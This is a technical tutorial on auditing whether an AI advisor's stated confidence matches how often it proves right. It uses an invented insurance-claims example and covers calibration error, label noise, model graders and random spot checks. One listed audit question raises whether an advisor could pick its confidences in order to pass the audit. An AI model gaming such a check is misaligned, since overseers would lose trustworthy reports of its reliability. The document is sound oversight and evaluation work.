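# Auditing the calibration of an AI advisor from interaction transcripts

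## What a calibration audit checks

A calibration audit checks whether an AI advisor's stated confidence matches how often its recommendations prove right. The advisor might be a chatbot that helps a nurse decide which patients to refer. The auditor collects the recommendations and their stated confidence from the transcripts, then finds out which recommendations proved right. If about 800 of 1,000 recommendations made with 80% confidence proved right, the advisor was well calibrated at that level. If only 650 did, it was overconfident, and anyone who relied on the 80% figure took more risk than they knew.

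Calibration is an older idea than AI advisors. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025), a survey of the field, places it in the literature on forecasting and illustrates it with rain forecasts. Over all the days to which a calibrated forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain, it rains on 60%. An advisor's overall accuracy ("right three times in four") is no substitute, because the person who receives a recommendation has to decide how far to trust that one, and the stated confidence is often the only guide.

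Stated confidence, written v, is the probability that the advisor gives, in numbers or words, for its recommendation being right. The outcome, written y, is 1 if the recommendation proved right and 0 if it did not, by a rule that the auditor fixed in advance. The advisor is perfectly calibrated if, for every value of v that it uses,

E[y | v] = v.

The left-hand side is the expected outcome among the cases where the advisor states v. Since y is either 0 or 1, this is the long-run share of those recommendations that prove right. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) states the same condition for any collection of pairs (v, y). An auditor needs only these pairs and can work without access to the model's internals. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) describes auditing as estimating the calibration error to within a chosen margin from a random sample of predictions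 and outcomes.

Calibration is a property of a collection of cases, not of a single case. Gopalan and Hu point out that one calibrated forecaster can give tomorrow a 60% chance of rain and another 30% without contradiction, because they group the days differently. The results in a finite record also need not match the stated probabilities exactly. A perfectly calibrated advisor that states 0.55 a hundred times will seldom be right exactly 55 times.

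### An invented example

Suppose an advisor tells an insurer's reviewers whether a claim is valid. The invented data for this example cover 1,000 resolved recommendations from 400 conversations, where "resolved" means the insurer has since established whether the recommendation was right. The advisor used only five confidence values.

| Stated confidence | Recommendations | Proved right | Share right |
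|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 100 | 54 | 0.54 |
| 0.65 | 150 | 96 | 0.64 |
| 0.75 | 250 | 180 | 0.72 |
| 0.85 | 300 | 237 | 0.79 |
| 0.95 | 200 | 180 | 0.90 |
| All | 1,000 | 747 | 0.747 |

The calibration gap is the advisor's mean stated confidence minus the share of cases it got right, in whatever set of cases the auditor chooses. A positive gap means overconfidence. Here the mean stated confidence is 0.785 and the share right is 0.747, so the gap is 0.038. Among cases with a stated confidence of 0.85, the share right is 0.79, so the gap is 0.06.

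In 200 of the 300 cases at 0.85, the reviewer had already leaned the same way as the advisor, and the advisor's recommendation proved right in 168 of them. In the other 100, the reviewer had leaned the other way, and the recommendation proved right in 69. Of the 200 recommendations at 0.95, 60 concerned high-stakes claims, and 48 of those proved right. Of the remaining 140, 132 proved right.

### Calibration is not usefulness

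A calibrated number is convenient because its user can act on it directly. In Gopalan and Hu's example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day has a loss of 0.1 and being caught without one on a wet day has a loss of 0.9, so the best rule is to carry it whenever the chance of rain is at least 0.1. If the forecast is calibrated and is the only information the user has, that rule works when applied directly to the forecast, even if a better forecaster could have known more.

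For the insurer, suppose a manual check of a claim costs 1 unit and always catches a wrong recommendation, while a wrong recommendation that slips through costs 5. Skipping the check costs less on average when the recommendation has a better than 0.80 chance of being right, so a reviewer who believes the advisor will skip it when the stated confidence is 0.85 or 0.95. Among the 300 cases at 0.85, she expects 45 errors but gets 63. Because the advisor's overconfidence led her to skip the checks, these errors cost 315 units, slightly more than the 300 units it would have cost to check every case.

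An advisor that attached a confidence of 0.747 to every recommendation would be perfectly calibrated on this record. But the reviewer would have no reason to treat any claim differently, so she would check all 1,000, for a loss of 1,000 units. With the overconfident advisor, she made 500 checks and let through 83 errors at 5 units each, for a total loss of 915. If that advisor had stated the observed shares (0.79 where it said 0.85, and so on), she would have skipped checks only in the top group, and her loss would have been 900. Compared with checking everything, the overconfident advisor therefore saved her 85 of the 100 units it would have saved if calibrated, while the constant-confidence advisor would have saved her none.

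The base rate is the share of outcomes equal to 1 in the whole record. Gopalan and Hu point out that a predictor that always gives the base rate is perfectly calibrated, and so is the best possible predictor. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) compares two forecasters in a place where it rains on half the days. One says 50% every day. The other is nearly always certain and correct, but its rare hesitant forecasts are off by two percentage points. Only the first is perfectly calibrated, but the second is more useful for planning a picnic. According to *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025), stating the base rate every time earns an equal or lower calibration error on all previously known measures. An audit that rewards only low calibration error therefore encourages advisors to state the base rate, which doesn't help people tell one case from another.

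*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) defines calibration relative to a grouping of cases. An advisor that always reports the base rate passes when all cases are in one group. As the groups get finer, the test gets stricter, until only the true probabilities pass when the groups are as fine as the information about each case allows. Every practical audit uses a grouping between these two extremes.

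An advisor can also be good at telling cases apart but badly calibrated. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) evaluate ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, using data from 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. When one woman with a malignant tumour and one with a benign tumour are picked at random, the model gives the woman with the malignant tumour the higher probability 91% of the time. Yet there were 23% more malignant tumours than its probabilities implied. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every probability by 100 would not change the 91%, but would steer even women at extremely high risk away from the surgery they need.

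### The Brier score

Many evaluations report one number for the quality of probabilities, the Brier score. It is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (vᵢ − yᵢ)².

A Brier score of zero is perfect, and an advisor that always gives a probability of 0.5 scores 0.25. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, notes that the score is strictly proper, which means that its expected value is lowest only when the stated probabilities are the true ones. That makes it a sound overall grade, but it is a poor test of calibration because it also depends on how well the advisor tells cases apart.

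A decomposition that Allan Murphy published in 1973 separates the ingredients. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) applies it to language models' reports of their own confidence:

Brier score = calibration − resolution + uncertainty.

The calibration term is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the fraction correct, weighted by how often the advisor uses each confidence value. Resolution is the average squared gap between the fraction correct at each confidence value and the overall fraction correct, so it grows as the advisor separates likely successes from likely failures. Uncertainty is the overall fraction correct times the fraction incorrect, so it depends only on the outcomes. For the insurance data, calibration minus resolution plus uncertainty is 0.0018 − 0.0114 + 0.1890 = 0.1794.

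Almost all of that score comes from the unpredictability of the claims, and miscalibration accounts for one hundredth of it. The constant advisor, with no miscalibration and no resolution, scores 0.1890. The original advisor would have the same score to three decimal places if it had stated every confidence 0.143 lower. It would then have been heavily underconfident, with a gap of −0.105, but just as good at sorting claims as before. Someone who saw only the two scores could not tell which advisor needs its confidences raised and which cannot sort claims at all.

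### What miscalibrated confidence does to people

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people ignore an AI's stated confidence. If they did, miscalibration would matter less. The researchers gave 184 people 20 hard logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The researchers scripted the advice to be right in 10 of the 20 puzzles (50%), well above the roughly 26% that people had solved unaided in a pilot. In 8 puzzles the confidence matched the advice (high when it was right, low when it was wrong), in 7 it was the reverse, and in 5 it was medium.

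Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after the advice when its confidence fitted (95% confidence interval 18 to 23), but by only 2 points when it did not (0 to 4). Misfitting confidence did harm whether the advice was right or wrong. When the advice was wrong, participants who had started with the right answer ended with a wrong one in roughly 12% of cases with fitting confidence and 32% with misfitting confidence (odds of 0.14 and 0.46). When the advice was right, participants who had started with a wrong answer stayed wrong in 35% and 86% of cases, respectively (odds of 0.54 and 6.29).

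These are large effects, but Fregosi and colleagues apply "calibrated" to each puzzle separately, not in the sense of E[y | v] = v. An advisor that is right in 80% of the cases where it says 80% is perfectly calibrated in that sense, yet their scheme would still count every one of its confident errors as miscalibrated. The experiment measured the harm done by misleading confidence in a given case, not what an insurer would gain by closing a gap of 0.06. All participants also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so differences in difficulty between the two sets may account for some of the result.

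*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) reports experiments that inflated the confidence of roughly calibrated advice without changing the recommendations. People did better with the inflated version. In a British sample with 50 participants per task, final accuracy was 8.5 points higher in dating paintings and 1.7 points higher in recognising cities. This is probably because people underuse good advice. In the earlier data the researchers used to model human behaviour, participants changed their response only about half the time, though the advice was generally more accurate than they were. The inflation also kept the order of the confidences, so more confident advice was still more likely to be right. The misfitting puzzles in the Italian experiment destroyed that relationship. Vodrahalli and colleagues do not recommend their method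 for practical use. They tested no experts and gave participants no feedback that could have shown them the confidence was inflated.

In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants judged from the stated confidence alone whether an AI's answer was correct, and found out immediately whether they were right. With this feedback, they learned to discount overconfidence and compensate for underconfidence, and they improved even when higher confidence meant lower accuracy. A claims reviewer may wait months for an outcome, and by then the confidence that came with the advice has to be found in an old transcript. An audit recovers that feedback for many cases at once. Even a designer who wants to skew the stated confidence for the reader's benefit needs an audit, because choosing a sensible adjustment requires knowing how far off the confidence already is.

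There is also a theoretical reason why calibration on average may fail the person who gets the advice. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove that an advisor's confidence can be perfectly calibrated while every policy of trusting the advisor more when its confidence is higher is worse than the best available policy. This can happen because the person has her own view, and confidence that is right on average across the views she might hold may be wrong given the one she does hold. It is therefore worth recording which way the reviewer leaned.

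### The questions, in order

For the insurance advisor, an auditor has to answer these:

1. What goes into the audit table, the data set with one row per recommendation? Someone must decide what counts as a recommendation, what number "fairly sure" stands for, and what makes a recommendation right, all before looking at the results.
2. How large is the error? Overconfidence at one level can cancel underconfidence at another in the overall gap, so auditors usually average the absolute gaps instead (the expected calibration error, or ECE). An advisor that uses hundreds of different values, and not five, makes even that harder.
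3. Could chance alone have produced it? The 1,000 recommendations come from only 400 conversations, and errors within a conversation may go together.
4. Are there enough decisions to detect a gap larger than the tolerance, the most that the insurer has decided in advance to accept? This one needs an answer before anyone collects data.
5. Does the advisor's confidence hold up in the cases that matter most, such as the 60 high-stakes claims at 0.95?
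6. Does it hold up given what the reviewer already thought? Calibration of this kind, conditional on both parties' latest views, goes by the name of conversation calibration.
7. Is it still holding up as new decisions come in, and how often may the auditor look without raising false alarms?
8. Do the results carry over when the mix of claims changes, or when the developer replaces the model?
9. Could the advisor have chosen its confidences in order to pass?
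10. What may the insurer then claim about the advisor, and for which uses?

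## Turning transcripts into data that can be tested

Transcripts rarely contain stated confidence or outcomes in usable form, so an auditor has to extract them, and every choice she makes in doing so affects the result. If she can see the outcomes while making those choices, she can unintentionally bias the result towards the answer she expects. She should therefore write down and date her extraction rules before she opens the outcome file.

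### The event and its rule

Suppose the insurer's advisor tells a reviewer that it is 85% sure a claim is valid. The recommendation might count as right if the insurer paid, if the reviewer agreed, or if an investigator later confirmed the claim. Payment and agreement depend partly on the advice, so they are poor evidence that it was right. A workable rule might count the recommendation as right if an investigator who has not seen it reaches the same verdict within 180 days, using the facts as they stood when the advisor gave it. The rule should also settle in advance how to score less clear cases, such as claims that the customer withdraws or that turn out to be half valid.

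The auditor also has to check which event the advisor's probability refers to. If the advisor recommends accepting a claim and gives "a 15% chance that this claim is invalid", its stated confidence in the recommendation is 0.85.

Exclusions should also be decided before the outcomes are known. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and state a probability for each. They dropped 13 after an audit, and only then set the model to work on the other 87. This order prevented them from dropping a conjecture because of how the attempt went. Because of the 50% cutoff, the study can't be used to assess the model's calibration at lower confidences.

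### Which number counts

An advisor may give a confidence of 0.75, then raise it to 0.95 after the reviewer objects. The audit should use the last number given before the reviewer acted, because that is the one she relied on. Earlier numbers should be recorded in separate columns.

The choice matters because calibration can get worse as a conversation goes on. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, became more overconfident in its second reply, after a persuasive follow-up message. On average, the answer changed from right to wrong in 23.7% of the conversations where confidence rose. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) studies conversations where the user supplies more information at each turn, so confidence ought to rise. Real transcripts contain both persuasion and new information, so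 a rise in confidence is not in itself a sign of overconfidence.

Extraction is easiest when the operator has made the advisor answer in a fixed format. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, asked models for an option letter, a justification of at most 30 words and a whole number from 1 to 100, and accepted only responses with a valid letter and a number. Even with a fixed format, an auditor can misread the number. In preliminary tests for *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026), models sometimes reversed the scale, using higher numbers for less likely events. An auditor should therefore check a sample of extracted values against the transcripts by hand.

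It is unsafe to fill gaps in the data by asking the model again how sure it was. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) held 99 trivia answers fixed for each of two models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked for the confidence again in equivalent words. The numbers moved by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and between 4% and 9% of them crossed 0.8, which is also the point at which the insurer's reviewer stops checking. When asked afterwards, DeepSeek gave a mean confidence of 0.776, though it was right 90.9% of the time. The numbers it had stated along with its answers were much closer to its actual accuracy.

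The probabilities that a model assigns internally to its next words are no substitute either. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) studied a model that had to pick puzzle pieces from a partner's description. Its internal probabilities averaged 0.97, while 53% of its choices were right. When they asked it separately how likely each piece was, its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.44 to 0.15. It is legitimate to audit either the internal probabilities or the separately requested ones, but the insurer would not learn from either audit whether the number its reviewer saw was calibrated.

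### Words in place of numbers

An advisor that speaks naturally will express confidence with phrases like "very likely" or "I'm fairly sure". *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) lists three ways to turn such phrases into numbers: use the values people assign to them, learn the values from a small set of answers already marked right or wrong, or have another language model interpret each phrase in context.

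Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, carried out the first two side by side. They compiled a table of values for 115 phrases from earlier psychology research, averaging 336 human ratings per phrase. They then fitted a second table to GPT-4o's answers to science questions, choosing the values that best predicted which answers were correct. People put "very likely" at 0.853, but the fitted value was 0.355. For "almost certain", the values were 0.92 and 0.677.

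The fitted table may help someone predict GPT-4o's mistakes, but using it in an audit would be circular. Values fitted to the outcomes are calibrated by construction, as far as the fit allows, so they hide the miscalibration that the auditor is looking for. The reviewer who reads "very likely" doesn't have the table to interpret it. Some of the fitted values also look fragile. "Likely" came out at 0.000, probably because the value rests on a handful of answers and not because GPT-4o used the word only when it was wrong.

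So the auditor needs to know what the advisor's readers take the phrase to mean, and readers differ. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reports that people use "possible" for probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%. They read the same phrase as a higher probability when the event is common and, at equal base rates, when its consequences are severe. Petridis and colleagues asked 19 language models to assign numbers to 11 phrases. The models ranked the phrases as people do but mostly gave higher values, with "possible" at about 51 compared with a human average of about 37.

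The insurer could ask its own reviewers to assign numbers to the advisor's phrases, fix the averages before looking at outcomes, and repeat the analysis with a low and a high reading of each phrase. If the advisor had said "very likely" in all 300 cases at 0.85, the human value of 0.853 would give a calibration gap of 0.063, while a reviewer reading of 0.79 would give no gap.

### Recommendations with no stated confidence

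*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of 15 models on 200 four-option questions, treats a refusal or an unreadable response as a random answer with 25% confidence. Leaving such responses out would make the models that refuse most often on hard questions look better than they are. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering systems, leaves such responses out but lists them. In one of its sets, 118 of 122 scored answers had a usable number.

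A missing confidence value has a natural replacement for a four-option question, but not for an insurance claim. Entering 0.5 would attribute to the advisor a number that nobody read. It is better to keep the row, leave the confidence blank, and report how many such rows there are and how often their recommendations proved right. If these recommendations do much worse than the rest, any good result holds only for recommendations that came with a number.

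Rows with no stated confidence may be common, because models seldom express uncertainty unprompted. In the puzzle task of Poelitz and colleagues, three models asked for clarification on only 3.5% to 16.7% of turns. People who used the model's ordinary message to judge recorded moves accepted 78% of the wrong ones, apparently without treating the lack of stated confidence as a warning.

### The audit table

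Part of the insurer's audit table might look like this while some outcomes are still open:

| Conversation | Date | Model version | Stated confidence | Claim type | Stakes | Reviewer's lean | Outcome | Chance of check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 118 | 3 March | 2.1 | 0.85 | Motor | Ordinary | Same | 1 | 1 |
| 118 | 3 March | 2.1 | 0.95 | Injury | High | Same | 0 | 1 |
| 119 | 4 March | 2.1 | 0.85 | Home | Ordinary | Opposite | Not checked | 0.2 |
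| 120 | 9 March | 2.2 | 0.75 | Motor | Ordinary | Opposite | 1 | 0.2 |

The conversation number groups errors that may be related. Claim type and stakes allow subgroup analysis. The reviewer's lean is the view she held before the advice. The table includes the date and model version because a provider can replace the model without notice, and a result from version 2.1 may not hold for 2.2. The last column is needed when nobody can check every outcome.

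### How far off language models have been

Several recent studies have built tables of this kind from exam questions, where an answer key supplies the outcomes. The largest, by Choi and colleagues, covers ten models on 8,000 text questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro and eight models on 1,000 questions with images from MMMU-Pro. On the text questions, more confident answers were generally right more often, and Claude Sonnet 5 was the best calibrated, but several models were strongly overconfident. On the image questions, all eight models were overconfident on average, with the largest gap at 59.6 points. Claude Sonnet 5 had a gap of 10.1 points and an ECE of 0.108, which are nearly equal because almost all of its error was overconfidence.

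Other tests gave different results. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the easier of two conditions. On ConfidenceBench, Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, and five of the 15 models had a worse Brier score than they would have got by guessing at random and stating 25% confidence every time. Claude Sonnet 5 had an ECE of 0.108 on image questions but 0.048 on Meyer and colleagues' trivia questions, though the latter covers only 99 answers.

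Calibration evidently depends on the task as well as the model, so an insurer cannot reuse a benchmark's figure. The benchmarks also had answer keys, which the insurer lacks, and even answer keys contain mistakes.

### Errors in the outcomes

Suppose an advisor states 0.95 and is right 95% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but a careless clerk flips 3% of the outcome labels at random. The share recorded as right is then

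0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.923,

and the audit finds a false gap of 2.7 points. Many more right recommendations than wrong ones were available to be flipped, so the errors do not cancel.

More generally, let θ be the true share right, s the chance that a right recommendation gets the label "right", and f the chance that a wrong one does. The recorded share r, and the correction that Choi and colleagues derive from it, are

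r = sθ + f(1 − θ), and so θ = (r − f) / (s − f).

With s = 0.97 and f = 0.03, a recorded share of 0.923 corrects to a true share of 0.95. Random flips pull every share towards one half, so they distort shares most at the top of the scale. At a true share of 0.55, the same clerk creates a false gap of only 0.3 percentage points. The result looks like overconfidence that grows with confidence, roughly the pattern in the insurer's data. If 3% of those labels were flipped, the true share right at 0.95 confidence would be about 0.926 instead of 0.90, and the clerk's errors would account for half of the gap there.

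Meyer and colleagues found errors of this kind in a published answer key. They scored 100 trivia answers from each of two models, DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 5, then read every answer marked wrong. Four of DeepSeek's and three of Sonnet's were right. In one case, the key listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, but the model had correctly answered eight. After these corrections and the removal of one disputed question, measured accuracy rose from 0.86 to 0.909 for DeepSeek and from 0.88 to 0.919 for Sonnet. But because they reread only the answers marked wrong, their corrections could only raise measured accuracy. An insurer should recheck a random sample of the answers marked right as well as those marked wrong.

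### Model graders

An auditor with thousands of outcomes to settle may want a language model to grade them, but model graders make mistakes. In the same study, Claude Sonnet 5 compared 100 biographical claims with Wikipedia and marked 20 as contradicted, and the researchers overturned 15 of those 20 after checking them by hand. In *CUAAudit*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) had five models judge from a screenshot whether a computer-using agent had finished its task. Accuracy ranged from 0.91 on the easiest benchmark to 0.66 on the hardest, and the graders often disagreed with one another. Those were older models, but a newer grader may still share the advisor's misconceptions. In the work of Meyer and colleagues, DeepSeek made nine trivia errors and repeated four of them all three times it was asked the question again.

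To check a grader, the auditor draws a random sample from all its verdicts, favourable and unfavourable, and has people label those cases without seeing the verdict or the advisor's confidence. The auditor then uses the labels to estimate the grader's s and f, ideally at each confidence level, and puts these estimates into the correction above.

Overall accuracy is not enough. Imagine a grader that accepts 95% of right recommendations and 30% of wrong ones. On the 300 cases at 0.85, where the true share right is 0.79, it gives the correct verdict about 90% of the time. Yet it accepts 81.35% of the recommendations, so the gap seems to be 3.7 points when it is really 6. The correction recovers the truth, (0.8135 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) = 0.79, but at a cost in precision. Choi and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected share as

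[q(1 − q)/M + θ²s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − θ)²f(1 − f)/n₀] / (s − f)²,

where q is the share that the grader accepts, M the number of verdicts, and n₁ and n₀ the numbers of right and wrong recommendations in the human-labelled sample. With 300 verdicts and 100 human labels (79 right, 21 wrong), the standard error is 5.6 points. With unlimited verdicts it would still be 4.4. The 100 human labels alone, with no grader, would give 4.1.

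That outcome is typical of what Choi and colleagues found. They tested 56 pairings of a model with a grader on MMLU-Pro, and in only six could the grader reduce the number of human labels needed, even under ideal conditions. On MMMU-Pro there were none. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but an auditor relying on it would have needed four times as many human labels as one who checked answers directly. Other ways of combining human and machine labels can do better, such as adjusting the grader's average over all cases by the average difference between human and machine labels in the sample, but they all still need human labels.

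### Outcomes that nobody recorded

Suppose the insurer follows up a claim only when the reviewer had leaned the same way as the advisor. When she had leaned the other way, she settles the claim herself and nobody finds out whether the advisor was right. Of the 300 cases at 0.85, the record includes only the 200 where they agreed. The advisor was right in 168 of these, or 84%, so it looks almost perfectly calibrated. Its true accuracy across all 300 cases is 79%, because the 100 missing cases include 31 of the 63 errors.

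More data of the same kind would not help. Choi and colleagues bound what can be concluded from such a record without further assumptions by treating all the missing outcomes as wrong, then all as right. For the insurer, the share of correct answers is between 168/300 and 268/300, or 56% and 89%. The advisor could be anywhere from overconfident by 29 points to underconfident by 4.

### Outcomes that the advice changes

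Advice can also change the outcome it predicts. For example, an advisor tells a nurse that a patient will deteriorate without a referral, the nurse refers him, and treatment prevents the deterioration. A rule that checks only whether he deteriorated would mark the advice as wrong, though it may have been right. Reweighting the records cannot fix this, because nobody observed what would have happened without the referral.

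The simplest way to keep the advice from affecting the outcome is to choose an event that was already settled when the advisor spoke. For example, an audit can test predictions about whether a claim was valid on the day of the advice, provided that the investigator who establishes this does not see the recommendation. When the event is still in the future, the operator can log the advisor's recommendations in a random set of cases without showing them to anyone, and audit the advisor's confidence in those cases. This is acceptable only where withholding the advice does no serious harm, which excludes many of the cases that matter most. For these, the audit can describe what happened when people received the advice, but not how good the prediction would have been if nobody had received it.

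### Random spot checks

Missing outcomes, unlike altered ones, have a general remedy. The auditor gives every case a known, non-zero chance of a check, draws at random, and weights each checked case by one over its chance. This is inverse-probability weighting. Let πᵢ be the chance that case i gets a check, and let Hᵢ be 1 if it got one and 0 if it did not. The estimate is

calibration gap = (1/n) Σ (Hᵢ/πᵢ)(vᵢ − yᵢ).

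A case with a one-in-five chance counts five times, standing in for itself and four similar cases that nobody checked.

Of the insurer's 300 cases at 0.85, the 200 where the reviewer agreed all have outcomes, so their chance of having one is 1. Their stated confidences add up to 170, and 168 proved right, a difference of 2. If the insurer checks each of the other 100 cases with probability 0.2, it might check 20 and find that 14 were right. The difference for those 20 is 17 − 14 = 3, which is weighted by 1/0.2 = 5 to give 15. The estimated gap is then (2 + 15)/300 = 0.057, close to the true 0.06. Without the weights, the estimate would be 5/220 = 0.023.

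A case with chance π of being checked adds (v − y)²(1 − π)/π to the variance of the sum, so a smaller π means more variance. In this example, random selection alone gives the estimate a standard error of 3.3 points. If the chance were 0.05, the insurer would check about five of the 100 cases and the standard error would be 7.1 points, which is larger than the gap.

The method fails if staff quietly pick cases that look interesting, or if some cases have no chance of being checked. Auditors therefore record each case's chance of being checked in the audit table when they draw the sample. They can also vary this chance by confidence level to reduce the number of labels they need, and use similar weights to adjust the results to a different mix of cases.

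### Selective auditing

In *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026) build random checks into a system's daily operation. They use "audit" to mean that an expert reviews a single decision and corrects it if it is wrong. They aim to keep the share of the system's errors that escape review close to a target α, with as few reviews as possible.

Their simplest method keeps a threshold τ. The expert reviews every decision whose confidence is below τ, and reviews the others with a small spot-check chance γ. Whenever a review uncovers an error, the threshold changes to

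τ + η(1 − π − α)/π,

where π is the chance that the decision had of being reviewed (1 or γ) and η is a step size. Take α = 0.2, γ = 0.1 and η = 0.1. An error found below the threshold lowers it by 0.02, since the expert would have caught that error anyway. An error found in a spot check raises it by 0.7, because one such find suggests about ten errors above the threshold. The expert will then review nearly everything for a while.

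The guarantee is that the expected number of unreviewed errors, divided by the expected number of all errors, differs from α by at most

(1/η + 1/γ) / N,

where N is the expected number of errors. It requires no calibration and no assumption about how the cases arise, and it holds even if the system adapts to earlier reviews. It does assume that the expert is always right. It is also weak in small records. With the insurer's 253 errors and the settings above, the margin is 20/253, so the share of errors that escape could be anything from 12% to 28%. A gentler step size of 0.01 would avoid the violent jumps, but the margin would grow to 43 points and the guarantee would mean very little. For systems that seldom err, Gibbs and colleagues offer a variant that limits unreviewed errors as a share of all decisions. There the margin shrinks with the number of decisions, and for the insurer's 1,000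 it would be 2 points.

They also developed more efficient versions and tested the methods on screening unsafe chatbot responses, coding interview transcripts and labelling data. The share of errors that went undetected was mostly close to the target, though two of the three methods slightly exceeded it on one of the two safety benchmarks.

A badly calibrated system can meet this guarantee, though it will need more reviews. The log is useful for auditing calibration because every decision had a known chance of review, so its outcomes can be used directly in the weighted formula. However, reviewed outcomes are sparsest at high confidence. While the threshold stays below 0.95, a spot-check chance of 0.1 would check only about 20 of the insurer's 200 recommendations at 0.95 confidence, with perhaps two errors among them.

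## Estimating calibration error with bins

The insurer's overall calibration gap is 0.038, but overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel in that figure. The expected calibration error (ECE) avoids this by taking the absolute gap at each confidence value before averaging:

ECE = E[ |E[y | v] − v| ].

The outer expectation averages over the confidence values in proportion to how often the advisor uses them. To estimate this from a finite record, auditors sort the cases into bins of similar confidence and compute

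binned ECE = Σ (n_b/n) |v̄_b − ȳ_b|,

where n_b is the number of cases in bin b, v̄_b their mean stated confidence and ȳ_b the share that proved right. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) gives both definitions and names two sources of error in the estimate: chance variation in the bin averages, and opposite gaps that a bin conceals.

The insurer's advisor used five values, so each value can have its own bin:

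(100 × 0.01 + 150 × 0.01 + 250 × 0.03 + 300 × 0.06 + 200 × 0.05) / 1,000 = 0.038.

The binned ECE equals the overall gap only because the advisor was overconfident at all five values. If it had been underconfident by one percentage point at 0.55 and 0.65, the binned ECE would still be 0.038, but the overall gap would be 0.033.

### The reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots the share of cases the advisor got right in each bin against the bin's mean stated confidence. A perfectly calibrated advisor's points lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation, and an overconfident advisor's points lie below it. For the insurer, the point at 0.55 is almost on the diagonal and the point at 0.85 is six percentage points below it. The binned ECE is the average vertical distance of the points from the diagonal, weighted by the number of cases in each bin.

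Van Calster and colleagues consider this plot, drawn with confidence intervals, the key tool for assessing calibration. A model can overestimate in one range and underestimate in another, which is easy to see on the plot but not in a summary number.

The plot is straightforward when the advisor uses only a few values, but when nearly every case has its own value, it depends on how the cases are binned. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) plots the same three months of daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins. The three diagrams look drastically different.

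### Chance inflates the estimate

Even a perfectly calibrated advisor will almost never have a binned ECE of zero. Because the formula takes absolute values, chance deviations in the bins add up instead of cancelling.

To approximate the size of the effect, suppose the advisor is perfectly calibrated. The share right in a bin then has a standard error of √(v(1 − v)/n_b), and a normally distributed error has an average absolute size of √(2/π), or about 0.80, standard errors. For the 300 cases at 0.85, the standard error is 0.021 and the average absolute error is 0.016. Averaging the absolute errors across all five bins, weighted by the number of cases in each, gives an expected binned ECE of about 0.021 for a perfectly calibrated advisor with the same confidences as the insurer's. With only 100 cases in the same proportions, the expected binned ECE would be about 0.068, nearly twice what was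 measured for the insurer's advisor on 1,000 cases.

Subtracting 0.021 from 0.038 does not give the true error, because chance inflates the estimate most when the true gaps are near zero. In that case, a deviation in either direction adds to the total. When the true gap is large, deviations mostly make it look a little larger or a little smaller, and these cancel. If the advisor's true shares were exactly those in the insurer's table, the expected binned ECE for a new record of 1,000 cases would be about 0.046, or 0.008 above the true value.

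Small test sets are common in published evaluations. Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, tested the stated confidence of four older open language models on 100 multiple-choice questions about business ethics. With 20 bins, the models' ECEs were 37.3%, 13.9%, 9.0% and 7.2%. Only the first model was significantly miscalibrated by the researchers' own method, although all four values look high. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *T-Cal*, warn that noise may also explain why one model has a slightly lower ECE than another, which is why they developed a formal test.

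### Bins hide gaps that cancel

The second bias works in the opposite direction. Suppose the 300 cases recorded at 0.85 were 150 cases at 0.82 and 150 at 0.88, which the auditor put in one bin. The advisor was right in 135 cases in the first group (90%) and 102 in the second (68%). It was therefore underconfident by 8 points in the first group and overconfident by 20 in the second, an average absolute gap of 14 points. But the bin's mean confidence is 0.85 and its share right is 0.79, so the auditor sees a gap of only 6 points.

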